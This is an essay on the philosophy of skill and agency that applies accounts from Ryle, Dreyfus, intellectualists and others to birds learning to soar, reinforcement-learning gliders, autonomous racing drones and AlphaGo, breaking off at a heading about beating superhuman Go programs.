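The most influential modern account comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, point to a passage where he compares skilled people with clocks and circus seals. A good clock keeps time and a well-drilled seal performs its tricks perfectly, but we don't call either intelligent. Both are well regulated, while skilled people regulate themselves, in that they are ready to notice and correct their mistakes, repeat what works and learn from others' examples.

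Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, uses walking to distinguish skill from habit. Adults walk along a pavement out of habit, without minding their steps. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, in a high wind, has to think about what he is doing. He tests his footing, saves effort and is ready for emergencies. If he slips, he tends not to make the same mistake again, and if he finds a useful trick, he keeps using it. For Ryle, a skilled agent "is still learning", so earlier performances change how he acts, whereas a habitual performance only repeats them.

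People also acquire skills differently from habits. Soldiers learn to slope arms by drill, repeating the same motions until they become automatic. Marksmanship and map-reading require training, which includes some drill but also develops the learner's judgement through criticism and example. Bäckström and Gustafsson cite Ryle's remark that a child who can recite the multiplication tables hasn't properly learned them unless the child can also say how many toes there are in a room with six people.

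A single performance doesn't reveal whether someone has a skill. A clown who trips on purpose may fall exactly as a clumsy man does. If a soldier hits the bull's-eye, Ryle would ask whether he can do it again when the wind strengthens or the target moves, whether his later shots get closer after a miss, and whether he can advise the soldier next to him. None of these tests is decisive alone, but a few varied performances are usually enough to tell whether he has the skill.

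Correcting errors is good evidence of skill only when the corrections fit what caused the errors. It is easy to build a machine that corrects errors without regard to their cause. Suppose a robot archer always moves its aim back toward the target by half the distance of its last miss. If its aim is off and its first arrow lands 40 cm to the right, the next three land 20, 10 and 5 cm to the right, which looks like learning. But if a single gust caused the first miss, the robot still moves its aim 20 cm to the left, so in calm air its next arrow lands 20 cm to the left. A good archer who had felt the gust would have left her aim alone.

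#### Skill without rules in the head

Ryle rejects the idea that skilled people must first consult rules in their minds and then apply them. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, illustrates the problem with flat-pack furniture. The instructions help only someone who knows how to follow them, which includes knowing how to use a screwdriver. If following instructions always required further instructions, nobody could ever start, so some skills must work without instructions.

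Ryle also describes a boy who learns chess by watching which moves other players allow. He can play correctly even if he can't state the rules. A boy who can recite the rules but can't make the right moves doesn't know how to play. By the same reasoning, a trained network can be skilled even if nobody can find explicit rules in it, and storing the rules of chess in a computer doesn't make it a chess player.

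#### Does a skilled agent have to be learning?

Hertzberg thinks Ryle conflates two senses of "automatically" when he contrasts habit with skill. The word can explain how someone does a thing well without paying attention, or why someone makes a mistake, as when a man goes to dress for dinner but absent-mindedly undresses and gets into bed. Only the second use suggests a lack of intelligence. If Hertzberg is right, the fact that a machine works automatically doesn't show that it lacks skill.

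Another difficulty is whether a skill must be learned. We would call a clown skilled even if he had tripped brilliantly the first time he tried. Bäckström and Gustafsson argue that Ryle can accept this. On their reading, he means that it always makes sense to ask how someone learned a skill, even if the answer is occasionally "I didn't have to." They doubt that anyone could be skilled at chess or at speaking English without having learned. Ryle observed that calling a bird a migrant doesn't imply that it learned to fly south, whereas saying that a soldier obediently fixed his bayonet does imply that he had learned something.

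Ryle's phrase "still learning" also seems too strong as a condition for having a skill at a given moment. A surgeon who lost all ability to learn this morning could still deal skilfully with unexpected bleeding this afternoon, though she would fall behind her colleagues over the years. Many trained networks are in a similar position because engineers stop adjusting their connections before release. Such a network may respond well to a new situation, but it won't improve from its earlier performances unless engineers retrain it or it has access to a record of them.

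### Knowing what to do

Philosophers who explain skill by knowledge of facts are called intellectualists. In 2001, Stanley and Williamson defended an intellectualist view of knowing how, rather than of skill. According to *Troubles with intellectualism*, they held that to know how to do something is to grasp a true proposition in a practical way. One of their examples was a pianist who has lost her arms but still seems to know how to play, even though she can't. Hertzberg replies that English uses "know how" both for being able to do something and for knowing how people do it. Swedish and German have different expressions for these, and the pianist has lost only the ability to play.

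Stanley and Williamson (2017) treat skill at an activity as a disposition to form the knowledge needed to guide it. They cite research on cricket, where a ball may travel at 160 km/h and reach the batter in under half a second. Advanced players begin to predict its path from the movement of the bowling arm and hand, before the bowler lets go. On this account, their skill gives them knowledge of where this particular ball is going, and that knowledge guides the shot.

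This explains why strength is not a skill. If one person can lift 100 pounds and another can lift 150 with the same technique, they know equally well how to hold the bar and when to use their full force. It also explains how players can improve their skills, by learning the relevant facts sooner, learning more of them, or getting better information.

Under this account, a stronger motor wouldn't make a tennis robot more skilled, but a camera that let it predict the ball's bounce earlier might. That depends on whether the prediction counts as knowledge. A functionalist could say it does if the robot's state reliably tracks the bounce and guides many different shots. But if knowledge requires beliefs that also influence many of the robot's other actions, the robot may play well without having any skill.

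Riley (2017), in *What skill is not*, objects that skill is subject to the will. A skilled person may not be disposed to use her skill or to form the knowledge that would guide it. A reformed pickpocket might make a point of not noticing open handbags, but she would still be skilled at picking pockets. Conversely, a man who always looks up sums on a reliable phone app is disposed to know the answers, but this doesn't make him skilled at arithmetic. Aristotle's requirement that the knowledge be one's own deals with the second case better than the first.

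Critics also question what intellectualists mean by knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* gives the example of a trained puppy. Saying that it knows how to sit on command is the same as saying that it knows it should sit on command, and neither means that the puppy has grasped a proposition. Similarly, "the robot knows where the ball will land" might mean only that the robot reliably gets its racket there. If so, this knowledge can't explain the robot's success.

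Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, argues that the debate over whether knowing how is knowledge of facts has misread Ryle, whose main question was what makes an action intelligent. Ryle rejected the idea that a bodily movement is unintelligent in itself and gets its intelligence from a separate mental cause. He also refused to reduce skill to blind habit.

#### Are some skills more intelligent than others?

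Carlotta Pavese's version of intellectualism has become more moderate. *Skills as knowledge* (2012), Rutgers University's announcement of a talk by Pavese, describes having a skill as a matter of knowing a truth. In *Intellectualisms*, Pavese (2026) explains skill and intelligence by knowledge but does not fully identify them with it. The account also extends, with qualifications, to what Pavese calls "subagentive intelligence", which leaves some room for intelligent processes in systems that are not agents.

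Pavese has also suggested that the practical way of grasping a truth involves motor representations, the states that guide skilled movement. In *Against intellectualism about skill*, Robertson and Hutto argue that this fails on empirical and theoretical grounds.

In *Intelligence Socialism*, Pavese argues that practical, bodily skills are no less intelligent than intellectual ones. The opposite view, which Pavese calls "elitism", has influenced intelligence tests since they began. The tests measure verbal, logical and mathematical abilities, but not drawing or manual dexterity. People also readily infer that a maths genius is a genius, but less readily infer that a football genius is one.

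How hard a task is to program is not a very good guide to how much intelligence it takes, because the difficulty depends partly on how well people understand the task. Nobody thinks that growing a kidney takes more intelligence than chess because it is harder to engineer. Pavese therefore loses little by setting aside the argument, made by some people in machine learning, that holding an egg without breaking it ranks above chess because it is harder to program. If Pavese is right, a robot that handles eggs skilfully shows intelligence as much as a program that plays chess skilfully does, but one still has to establish that the robot is skilled and not merely successful.

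### Controlling an action

The philosopher Ellen Fridland argued in 2014 that intellectualists overlook the fine control that distinguishes experts. A beginner may know how a violin bow should move and still play badly. Fridland's account includes control over strategy, attention and the movement itself. A violinist decides how to play a phrase, listens for the right things, and adjusts the pressure of the bow within a note. Practice improves all three, so even the pressure adjustments are more than a reflex.

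Joshua Shepherd gives a more general account, in which an agent has control to the extent that its behaviour repeatedly matches its plan across a large and well-chosen range of circumstances. Skill, on this account, is having enough control to do well by the standards of some activity.

The choice of circumstances can change the verdict. Suppose two robots carry trays of glasses in a restaurant. On dry floors, robot A reaches the table without a spill 99% of the time and robot B 90% of the time. On wet floors, A succeeds only 10% of the time and B 80%. If the floor is wet on one trip in twenty, the overall rates are

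A: 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 95%

B: 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 80% ≈ 90%.

If half the trips are on wet floors, A's rate falls to about 55% and B's to 85%. A has the better record in the first restaurant, but B seems more skilled at carrying trays. An average over common conditions can hide the flexibility that distinguishes a skill from a habit.

Of the accounts discussed so far, this one is the easiest for a machine to satisfy. The robot needs some state that works as a plan and guides its behaviour, but it doesn't need to know any facts in a demanding sense. This helps anyone comparing machines and animals, since one can measure control without first deciding what either believes.

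### Dreyfus and absorbed coping

Hubert Dreyfus thought experts rely on neither rules nor reasons. Learners may start with rules, but Dreyfus compared these to training wheels, which a cyclist eventually takes off. An expert, in his view, becomes absorbed in the activity and responds to the situation as a whole. Pavese recounts Dreyfus's story of a chess grandmaster who, when very short of time, sometimes found his arm making a move before he had taken in the position.

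Stanley and Williamson object that Dreyfus assumes reasons must be general rules. A basketball player may fake a throw because this defender is likely to fall for it now, which is a reason even though it is too specific to be a general rule. Ryle also disagreed with the idea that absorbed players stop thinking. Bäckström and Gustafsson quote his description of an expert tennis player who is thinking because he is attending to the game and applying what he has learned. The grandmaster's story fits Ryle's description better than it fits Dreyfus's conclusion, because the grandmaster's arm would have made bad moves if nothing in him had registered the position.

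Dreyfus was also an early critic of AI. His main target, according to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), was symbolic AI, which assumed that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols by formal rules. A computer that reads the word "hot" needs a rule to decide whether it means "spicy" or "at a high temperature". A programmer could write a rule to choose "spicy" if the text mentions a peppery dish, but a peppery dish can also be fresh from the oven. The rule then needs another rule for its exceptions, and so on. Dreyfus concluded that symbolic AI could never solve the problem of common sense.

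Brey draws a broader prediction from Dreyfus's view that intelligence depends on having a body and a human world. Under this prediction, digital computers would do well only at formal tasks, such as chess and logic, and would fail in the complex human world. It was wrong, as was Jaeger's similar claim about ambiguity and common sense. Language models have no bodies, but they can usually tell from context what "hot" means, and they understand text despite spelling mistakes, which Dreyfus thought would stop a computer.

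Brey's example of an informal problem is locking your keys in the car. The best solution might be a spare key, a loose window or a lift home. Language models now give sensible advice about this too, and driverless taxis deal with real traffic.

Dreyfus's narrower criticism of symbolic AI has lasted better. Engineers gave language models common sense by training them on an enormous amount of text, not by writing a rule for every context. He was also right to distrust the field's early optimism. In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted that by 1985 computers would be able to do any task a person could.

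Trained networks mostly don't follow explicit rules, so someone who accepts Dreyfus's account of skill can't dismiss them on that ground. But working without rules isn't enough for absorbed coping, since a table of stored products also gives answers without using the rules of multiplication. In Dreyfus's account, a situation calls for a response partly because of the agent's needs, so his followers could still deny that a machine without needs is coping with anything.

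### Fragile glass and learning machines

Kasirzadeh and McGeer apply Ryle's ideas directly to machines in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*. They begin with dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. A vase is fragile if it would break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. A disposition is strong if it reliably appears in the right conditions, and robust if it does so in a wide range of conditions. A dog that always sits for its owner but never for a stranger has a strong disposition that isn't very robust. The same is true of robot A, which carries trays well only on dry floors.

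A vase is fragile because of its structure, and it stays fragile without any effort. Abilities such as sitting on command or speaking a second language, by contrast, take practice, feedback and adjustment, and they fade without use. Kasirzadeh and McGeer accept that an exact physical double of a trained dog would have the dog's abilities without having practised, but the double would have to keep practising to retain them.

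Unlike a habit, which practice only maintains, a skill keeps changing with practice. Kasirzadeh and McGeer use this difference to explain how a finite brain can be ready for the endless variety of situations a driver might meet. The brain doesn't have to contain every response in advance, because the driver keeps learning as new situations arise.

They conclude that rule-based programs have dispositions like fragility. If an opponent repeatedly beats a chess program of this kind with the same strategy, the program won't develop a reply. Systems trained by reinforcement learning acquire their abilities through feedback on what they do, so their abilities are more like an agent's. Kasirzadeh and McGeer call these abilities "blended", since they are neither quite human habits nor quite human skills, and describe four ways in which they differ from human abilities:

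- **Acquisition.** People learn in varied surroundings, often from teachers who know which mistakes to expect. Simpler artificial systems learn from a limited set of training data and may pick up on features that nobody intended. More advanced ones can use what they learned in one task to help with another. Engineers can also copy a whole ability to a second machine, which no violin teacher can do for a pupil.
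- **Maintenance.** Musicians have to keep practising, while a trained network can remain unused without getting worse. But the constant adjustment that makes human abilities fade may also be what makes them so adaptable.
- **Reliability.** Tiredness, distraction and nerves cause people to fail. Machines avoid these problems, but simpler ones may fail when conditions differ only slightly from their training. Such failures are hard to predict because the change often wouldn't trouble a person. More advanced systems may do badly when they lack computing resources.
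- **Adaptability.** A competent driver can get used to a new car, or to driving on the other side of the road, with little practice. Kasirzadeh and McGeer judged that simpler systems couldn't adapt in this way, and that advanced ones were improving but still far from human flexibility.

These verdicts describe the systems of the early 2020s. A single language model can now write code, translate a letter and plan a journey without separate training for each, so not all artificial abilities are confined to one task. The four differences are still useful as questions to ask about a particular system.

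The division between rule-based and learning systems is not sharp. A programmer could add a rule that makes the chess program record its defeats and avoid the moves that led to them, and the program would then learn while still being rule-based. A reinforcement learner whose training has stopped is quite like the vase, since it keeps its ability without practice and may lose to the same strategy every time. The important distinction is whether a system is learning, which can change over time.

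One might also object that training a network is more like tempering glass with heat or chemicals than like practising. Unlike glass, though, a reinforcement learner changes in response to the results of its own attempts. But Kasirzadeh and McGeer define practice as something an agent does intentionally. On that definition, one has to know that a system is an agent before one can call its training practice, so its improvement can't by itself prove that it is an agent.

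The fact that human abilities fade seems even less important to what a skill is. A pianist who could take ten years off and play as well as before would be unusual, but no less skilled.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer think that human skill also involves responding to reasons. A skilled person understands why one approach works better than another, and can explain mistakes and benefit from criticism. They leave open whether future reinforcement learners could do this, but think the difference is probably one of degree. They suggest that such a system would have to represent its reasons explicitly. This is a stronger requirement than Ryle's, who describes a wit who makes good jokes and recognises bad ones but can't give anyone a recipe for them. The wit is surely skilled, so being able to state one's reasons can't be necessary for every skill.

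### A checklist for skill

The table turns these accounts into criteria for assessing an animal or a machine. The first three are closest to the ordinary meaning of skill, and a system that clearly fails any of them probably succeeds by habit or luck instead. The others are more disputed. A system that meets only some of them may be skilled on one account but not another.

| Criterion | Account | What to check |
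|---|---|---|
| Success comes from the system's own ability | Aristotle | Does it succeed repeatedly without prompting? |
| Performance is flexible | Ryle; Shepherd | Does it still succeed when conditions change? |
| It corrects its errors appropriately | Ryle | Do its corrections fit the causes of its mistakes? |
| It has fine control of the action | Fridland | Can it adjust details during the performance? |
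| Knowledge guides the action | Stanley and Williamson | Does it detect the relevant facts in time and use them? |
| It copes without consulting rules | Dreyfus | Can it deal with a case that no stored rule covers? |
| It acquired the ability by practice | Kasirzadeh and McGeer | Did feedback on its own attempts produce the ability? |
| It is still learning | Ryle; Kasirzadeh and McGeer | Does today's performance improve tomorrow's? |
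| The skill is subject to its will | Riley | Can it hold back or fail on purpose, for aims of its own? |
| It responds to reasons | Kasirzadeh and McGeer | Can it use criticism and explain why a method works? |

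## Is flying a skill in birds, and have machines acquired it?

The argument from birds to aeroplanes starts from the claim that a bird flies by its own agency and skill. If skill normally comes from practice, this claim is only partly true, though people seldom question it. A young bird can do some things in the air without ever having tried them, but needs weeks or years to do others well. Machines vary similarly. Engineers write the control rules of an airliner's autopilot, but some gliders and racing drones have learned by trial and error.

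### Flapping without practice

In the 1870s, the naturalist Douglas Spalding shut five young swallows in a box too small for them to stretch their wings, and their parents fed them through its wire front. One died. He released the other four once they had grown their flight feathers, and all of them flew, though two were unsteady.

A later experiment used mutant chicks that could flap their wings but couldn't fly because they lacked normal feathers. At 13 days old, they beat their wings about as fast as normal chicks, which can fly at that age. The wingbeat therefore develops even if it has never lifted the bird off the ground. On Dretske's account, a chick's flapping wouldn't be an action, because the chick didn't learn it.

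Lehmann and Bartussek (2016), in *Neural control and precision of flight muscle activation in Drosophila*, hold that flight in birds depends mainly on the maturing of muscles and nerves, but that birds learn to fly more efficiently in the days or weeks after they leave the nest. They also describe an experiment in which researchers kept fruit flies in a flat chamber, where they couldn't fly, for their first three days. These flies later had a top speed about 23% lower than that of experienced flies, and in quick turns they turned about 157° instead of 108°. Their flight muscles seemed to produce as much force as other flies' muscles, so weakness probably doesn't explain the difference. Fruit flies seem to gain finer control by flying, even though their flight is largely innate.

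Whether a swallow's first flight is skilled depends on the account of skill. If skill is simply control, as Shepherd holds, a swallow that coped with gusts on its first flight would already have some skill. If skill requires practice, the swallow has only a natural ability.

### Learning to land on a perch

Landing is harder than flapping, because a large bird has to lose nearly all its speed just as it reaches the perch. In *Optimization of avian perching manoeuvres* (2022), KleinHeerenbrink, France and colleagues used motion-capture cameras to record four captive Harris' hawks flying between two perches for food. One was an experienced adult, and three were young males that had flown only short distances. On their first few flights across a 12-metre gap, the young hawks flapped straight to the other perch. They soon switched to the path experienced birds take, diving with several powerful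 wingbeats and then gliding steeply up to the perch. Muscles and nerves hardly mature over a few flights, so this change is good evidence of learning.

Each hawk made 100 flights to get used to the task. KleinHeerenbrink and colleagues then recorded 1,585 more, with the perches 5, 7, 9 or 12 metres apart. The hawks switched from diving to climbing about 61% of the way across, whatever the distance. They had therefore learned a skill and not just a habit, because a hawk that merely repeated its routine from the 12-metre gap would have flown 7.3 metres before starting to climb, well past a perch 5 metres away.

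The hawks seem to have learned to stay in control until the last moment, even though this takes extra time and effort. According to a model of their flight, a deep swoop is neither the quickest path nor the one that uses the least energy. But it minimises the distance a hawk has to fly after its wings stall, when air no longer flows smoothly over them and the bird loses much of its control. On average, the model predicted where the hawks would switch from diving to climbing to within about 0.5% of the distance between the perches. A good pilot might also choose such a path, though the recordings don't show whether a hawk understands why it works.

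### Why older vultures climb faster

Vultures travel long distances by soaring. They circle in thermals, columns of warm rising air, then glide to the next one. Harel, Horvitz and Nathan (2016), in *Adult vultures outperform juveniles in challenging thermal soaring conditions*, fitted satellite trackers to griffon vultures in Israel and recorded their positions every second in flight. Eight of the birds had left the nest within the past two months, and nine were over five years old.

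In thermals, the adults climbed at an average of 1.6 metres per second and the juveniles at 1.26. At these rates, an adult gains 500 metres in about 5 minutes 12 seconds and a juvenile in about 6 minutes 37 seconds. Juveniles also flapped more often (in 5% of readings, compared with 2% for adults), and flapping takes far more energy than gliding.

Adults and juveniles had similar wings for their weight, and they climbed equally well when the wind changed little with height. When this change, called wind shear, was between 2 and 6 metres per second, it made thermals drift sideways, and adults climbed faster than juveniles on the downwind side. Harel and colleagues suggest that adults let the wind carry them into the strongest lift and then turn sharply, while juveniles have trouble staying centred.

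Harel and colleagues found no significant difference between the thermals that adults and juveniles used, but this is weak evidence that juveniles choose equally well. The estimated strength of the thermals averaged 1.2 for adults and 0.85 for juveniles, and with only 17 birds a real difference could easily go undetected. Vultures of different ages also forage together, so a young bird can join a thermal that an older one has found. It may then get a good result through another's ability, like the student who accepts every suggestion from a grammar checker.

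Comparing age groups also doesn't show that any bird learned. Poor fliers may die young, for example. If half of all fledglings climbed at 0.92 metres per second and half at 1.6, their average would be 1.26. If only the faster half survived, the adults would average 1.6 even though no bird had improved. The real juveniles' climb rates varied only about half as much as in this example, so early deaths probably don't explain the whole gap. But adults may also climb faster because their nervous systems have matured in ways that depend little on practice. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't observe gradual learning, since they tracked each bird for only about 12 days.

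### Eagles that leave the ridges

Nourani, Faure and colleagues (2024), in *Developmental stage shapes the realized energy landscape for a flight specialist*, followed 55 young golden eagles in the Alps for up to three years after they left their parents' territory. The study is a better test of learning because it tracks individuals as they age. The eagles' size and wing shape stay the same during this period, so growth can't explain a change in how they fly.

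For each stage of a flight, Nourani and colleagues compared where the eagle went with 50 other places it could have gone. Younger eagles kept to rugged ground near ridges, where wind blowing against a slope produces lift in predictable places. As they got older, they flew more readily over gentler ground, where they would have to find thermals. From these choices, Nourani and colleagues estimated that the share of the Alps an eagle could cross efficiently rose from 0.038% in the first week to 81% in the third year.

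That increase doesn't mean the eagles became two thousand times better at flying, because an area counted as flyable if it scored above 0.7 on an index. If many areas' scores rose modestly, from 0.65 to 0.75, all of them would be added to the total. Where an eagle flies also depends on what it is trying to do. Nourani and colleagues note that older eagles hunt more and may avoid the territories of adults that could kill them. Still, growing experience is a plausible reason for the move away from the ridges, and it fits the direct evidence from the hawks. Flapping may need little practice, but there is a good case that landing and soaring are skills.

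### A glider that learned to soar

*Glider soaring via reinforcement learning in the field* (Reddy, Wong-Ng et al., 2018) reports training a real glider with a two-metre wingspan to soar in thermals. Only one of the glider's two control layers learned.

The lower layer was a fixed feedback loop, much like a simple autopilot. It moved the control surfaces 400 times a second to reach a desired bank angle, which is how far the glider leans into a turn. If μ is the actual angle and μ_d the desired one, the loop makes the angle change at the rate

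dμ/dt = (μ_d − μ) / τ, where τ = 0.45 seconds.

If the glider is level and the desired angle is 15°, it begins to roll at 15 / 0.45 ≈ 33° per second and slows as it approaches that angle. After 0.45 seconds, it has about 5.5° left to roll. The loop can hold any angle it receives, but it cannot determine which angle would help the glider climb.

The upper layer learned to choose the bank angle from two cues. One was whether the air's upward movement was getting stronger or weaker along the glider's path. The other was whether the air was rising faster under the left wing or the right, which the glider could detect because the difference twists it to one side. Reddy and colleagues sorted each cue into positive, neutral or negative and allowed five bank angles, from 30° left to 30° right. This gave 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 states. In each state, the glider could lean 15° further left or right, or stay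 as it was.

The glider flew for 15 days. On 12 of them it took random actions, and on the other three it was more likely to take the actions that had worked best so far. A computer pooled the data from all the flights and estimated the long-term value of each action in each state. The resulting policy was a table of the best action for each of the 45 states. For instance, if lift is increasing ahead and is stronger on the left, the policy keeps the glider banked between 15° and 30° to the left. Some of the table resembles glider pilots' rule of thumb to bank less when the climb improves and more when it gets worse.

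To test the policy, Reddy and colleagues sent the glider to a fixed point 250 metres above the ground and measured its climb over three minutes. The median climb rate was 0.35 metres per second higher in 49 trials with the learned policy than in 37 trials with random actions. They excluded trials with little rising air. On one flight, the glider stayed up for about 12 minutes and spiralled to the height of low clouds.

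The gain of 0.35 is almost the same as the gap between adult and juvenile vultures, but this is a coincidence. A juvenile vulture can already soar, whereas the random policy uses no information about the air, so it is easy to beat. A good hand-written rule would be a tougher comparison. *Opportunistic soaring by birds* reports that engineers have built small gliders that use explicit rules to centre themselves in thermals.

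Soaring alone therefore doesn't show that a machine has learned anything. According to *Opportunistic soaring by birds suggests new opportunities for atmospheric energy harvesting*, the main unsolved problem for such gliders is finding distant thermals, and Reddy and colleagues' glider didn't have to search for them either.

People also supplied much of what the glider needed in order to learn. Reddy and colleagues chose the three actions, and they chose the two cues after testing candidates in simulations. They assumed that left and right turns mirror each other, so experience of one also counted for the other. As the reward, they used the increase in the air's upward speed at the next step. When they rewarded the upward speed itself, the glider failed to learn.

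This help doesn't by itself disqualify the glider, since evolution gave vultures their senses and appetites. A more important limitation is that the finished policy did not learn during a climb. It did adjust its thresholds for a strong cue to each day's turbulence, but it used a rule that people had written. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a soaring bird may instead keep revising its estimate of where the nearby thermals are.

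### A simulated glider and real vultures

*Revealing principles of autonomous thermal soaring in windy conditions* (Flato, Harel and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network trained to soar in simulation, including in the drifting thermals that give young vultures trouble. The network received the glider's speed, climb rate and angles, the wind speed, and a memory of the previous eight seconds.

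When Flato and colleagues rewarded their simulated glider only for climb rate, it lost stability and crashed. They added a penalty for instability, and it flew steadily but didn't stay near the thermal. It learned to soar only after they also penalised its distance from the thermal's centre. The network never received the centre's position, so the training used information that the glider lacked, as a flying instructor might. To prepare it for a range of winds, they also had to start with light ones and gradually make them stronger. The training took roughly 100 to 170 days of simulated flight.

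Flato and colleagues then trained a glider with a vulture's weight and wing area and compared it with 243 climbs by real vultures. Both circled at a radius of about 30 metres, with similar speeds, bank angles and climb rates. Part of this match was built in, because the researchers had assumed that vultures climb as well as possible and set the strength of the simulated thermals to fit the vultures' average climb rate and radius. The comparison shows that the network came close to the best possible climb in those thermals, but it is poor evidence that vultures and the network use the same procedure.

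Tests in changed conditions give better evidence about skill. A glider trained in thermals of one strength also did well in stronger ones, but poorly in weak ones. A glider without information about wind speed could learn to soar in one particular wind, but did badly in lighter wind. It might have looked just as skilled in the wind it was trained in, but its performance there was closer to a habit.

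### Drones that race champions

Human drone racers steer through a series of gates using video from a camera on the drone. According to *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), an autonomous drone called Swift became the first to beat champion-level pilots in 2022, reaching about 22 metres per second on an indoor track. Part of Swift's training relied on an external motion-capture system.

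Bahnam and colleagues' system, MonoRace, won a contest in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 with one camera, motion sensors and no outside help. The course had 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide, in a hall 100 metres long. The drone completed two laps in 16.56 seconds, reached about 100 km/h and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It took 16.59 seconds in its semi-final, while the winner of the other semi-final, between two people, took 20.74.

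MonoRace uses two neural networks. The first finds the gates in the camera image, and software combines its output with a map of the course and a model of the drone to estimate where the drone is and how it is moving. The second, which has only three layers of 64 artificial neurons, turns that estimate directly into commands for the four motors 500 times a second. It learned by reinforcement in a simulator, over something like millions of tries, according to Guido de Croon of the Delft team in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*.

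During training, Bahnam and colleagues randomly varied the simulated drone's physical properties, often by 40% or 50%, so that the network couldn't rely on exact values. This seems to have made the network quite robust. On its fastest lap, the forces on the real drone sometimes differed from the standard model by more than 30%, but the drone stayed under control. The system could also cope when half the camera images were corrupted. The most reliable version succeeded in 38 of 43 real flights, and most of its mishaps came from hardware or development problems.

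MonoRace was less flexible in other ways. It came only third in a race among four drones because it had no way to avoid the others. When a crash or repair shifted its camera, the team flew a cautious version of it round the course and used the recorded images to correct the settings. A human racer would adjust to a slightly tilted camera while flying.

The team also decided how much risk to take. It had trained several networks, some faster and some safer, and it used a faster one in the semi-final and final than in the quarter-final. A human pilot makes that decision herself, but MonoRace could not weigh a quick lap against the chance of a crash and switch networks accordingly.

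*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another entrant, which had separate modules for perception, planning and control. This drone reached 43.2 km/h in the main event, less than half MonoRace's top speed. Explicit planning counts towards agency on several accounts, so the drone may have been a less skilled racer than MonoRace despite having more of this part of agency. The designs also differed in other respects, so the result doesn't show that planning slowed the drone down.

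Human pilots can still beat autonomous drones. In January 2026, the human champion MinChan Kim beat a drone from another team, TII Racing, 5–4 in a best-of-nine match. According to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers, the match was tied 4–4 when the drone hit a gate in the ninth race and couldn't recover. A result that close can't establish which was better. The Delft team's system had trouble with other drones in 2025, but the team won the main multi-drone race at the same 2026 event, so that trouble was not a permanent limit of such machines.

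### Scoring five fliers

The table scores five fliers for minimal agency and for skill at the task each one performs. The skill scores give most weight to the first three items on the earlier checklist: success through one's own ability, flexibility and suitable correction of errors.

| Flier | Evidence about agency | Agency | Evidence about skill | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner on autopilot | Steers towards targets the crew set, but neither learns nor compares outcomes | Little or none | Reliable in the conditions its designers planned for | Little: a programmed routine |
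| Reddy and colleagues' glider | Learned from the results of its moves, but doesn't look ahead or set its own goals | Minimal, on some accounts | Soars better than chance in varied weather, but can't improve during a climb | Modest |
| MonoRace drone | Much the same as the glider | Minimal, on some accounts | Beat champions and coped with faults, but could not avoid other drones | High but narrow |
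| Fledgling vulture | Flies to meet its own needs and can change its course to do so | Clear | Soars well in light winds, less well when thermals drift | Limited at soaring |
| Adult vulture | Much the same as the fledgling | Clear | Climbs well even when thermals drift | High |

The agency scores of the glider and the drone are the most debatable. Butlin's account supports counting them as agents, because both learned from how their moves affected what came next. *Agency as a functional kind* would probably exclude them, since neither models what would happen if it acted differently. Barandiaran and colleagues would also exclude them, because neither has to fly to maintain itself. The vultures are agents on all these accounts, unless modelling outcomes requires more than a vulture can do.

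The two vultures are the clearest example of a difference in skill without a difference in agency. A fledgling that drifts out of a thermal and flaps back into it is acting as much as an adult that never loses the lift. Five years of flying may make the fledgling better at soaring, but it is already an agent. The glider and the drone also differ far more in skill than in agency.

The claim that the drone has more skill than agency is more controversial. Riley holds that skill is subject to the will, and the drone can't hold back for aims of its own. Anyone who accepts that condition should say that the drone performs superbly but isn't skilled. But anyone who measures skill by control over varied conditions has to rank the drone high, whether or not it is an agent. Its skill is also limited to racing. It couldn't stay up for hours in thermals as a vulture can, and a vulture couldn't follow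 it through the gates.

In Reddy and colleagues' control trials, the glider followed a random policy. It had the same wings, sensors and feedback loop as in the other trials, and it still flew, but it banked left or right by chance, whatever the air was doing. It had no skill at soaring, and its random turns were not choices. Someone watching from the ground would have seen a glider in flight in both sets of trials, and could have told in which set it had learned to soar only by watching how it responded to rising air.

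## Do AI systems that do cognitive work show agency or skill?

The MonoRace drone beat human champions but couldn't avoid other drones. Similarly, programs that play Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, are far better than people in most games but surprisingly weak in a few. Go is a good first case of cognitive work because engineers have described how they trained these programs, and other researchers have looked hard for their weaknesses.

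### How AlphaGo learned to play

AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. The following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. People often say that it learned by playing against itself, but self-play was only part of its training. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe three stages:

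1. A neural network learned to predict strong human players' moves from about 30 million positions in recorded games. This was supervised learning, and the network came to predict the player's move 57% of the time.
2. A copy of that network played against earlier versions of itself and learned by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It ended up beating the original network in more than 80% of games.
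3. Another network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. Its examples were some 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

During a match, AlphaGo also searched ahead. The first network suggested promising moves, and the program scored each resulting position by averaging the third network's estimate with the result of a quick, crude game played from there to the end. If the estimate was 0.4 and the quick game ended in a loss (−1), the position scored 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3. AlphaGo repeated this many times, focusing more on moves that looked good, and then played the move it had examined most often.

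The network trained on human games was better at suggesting moves than the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider more varied moves. But human games were not essential. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

AlphaGo has a better claim to minimal agency than the drone, because it works out where possible moves would lead before it chooses one. We know this because its engineers wrote the search, so we don't have to infer it from its victories. But it can only place stones, and its only goal is to win the game.

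### A trick that beats superhuman programs

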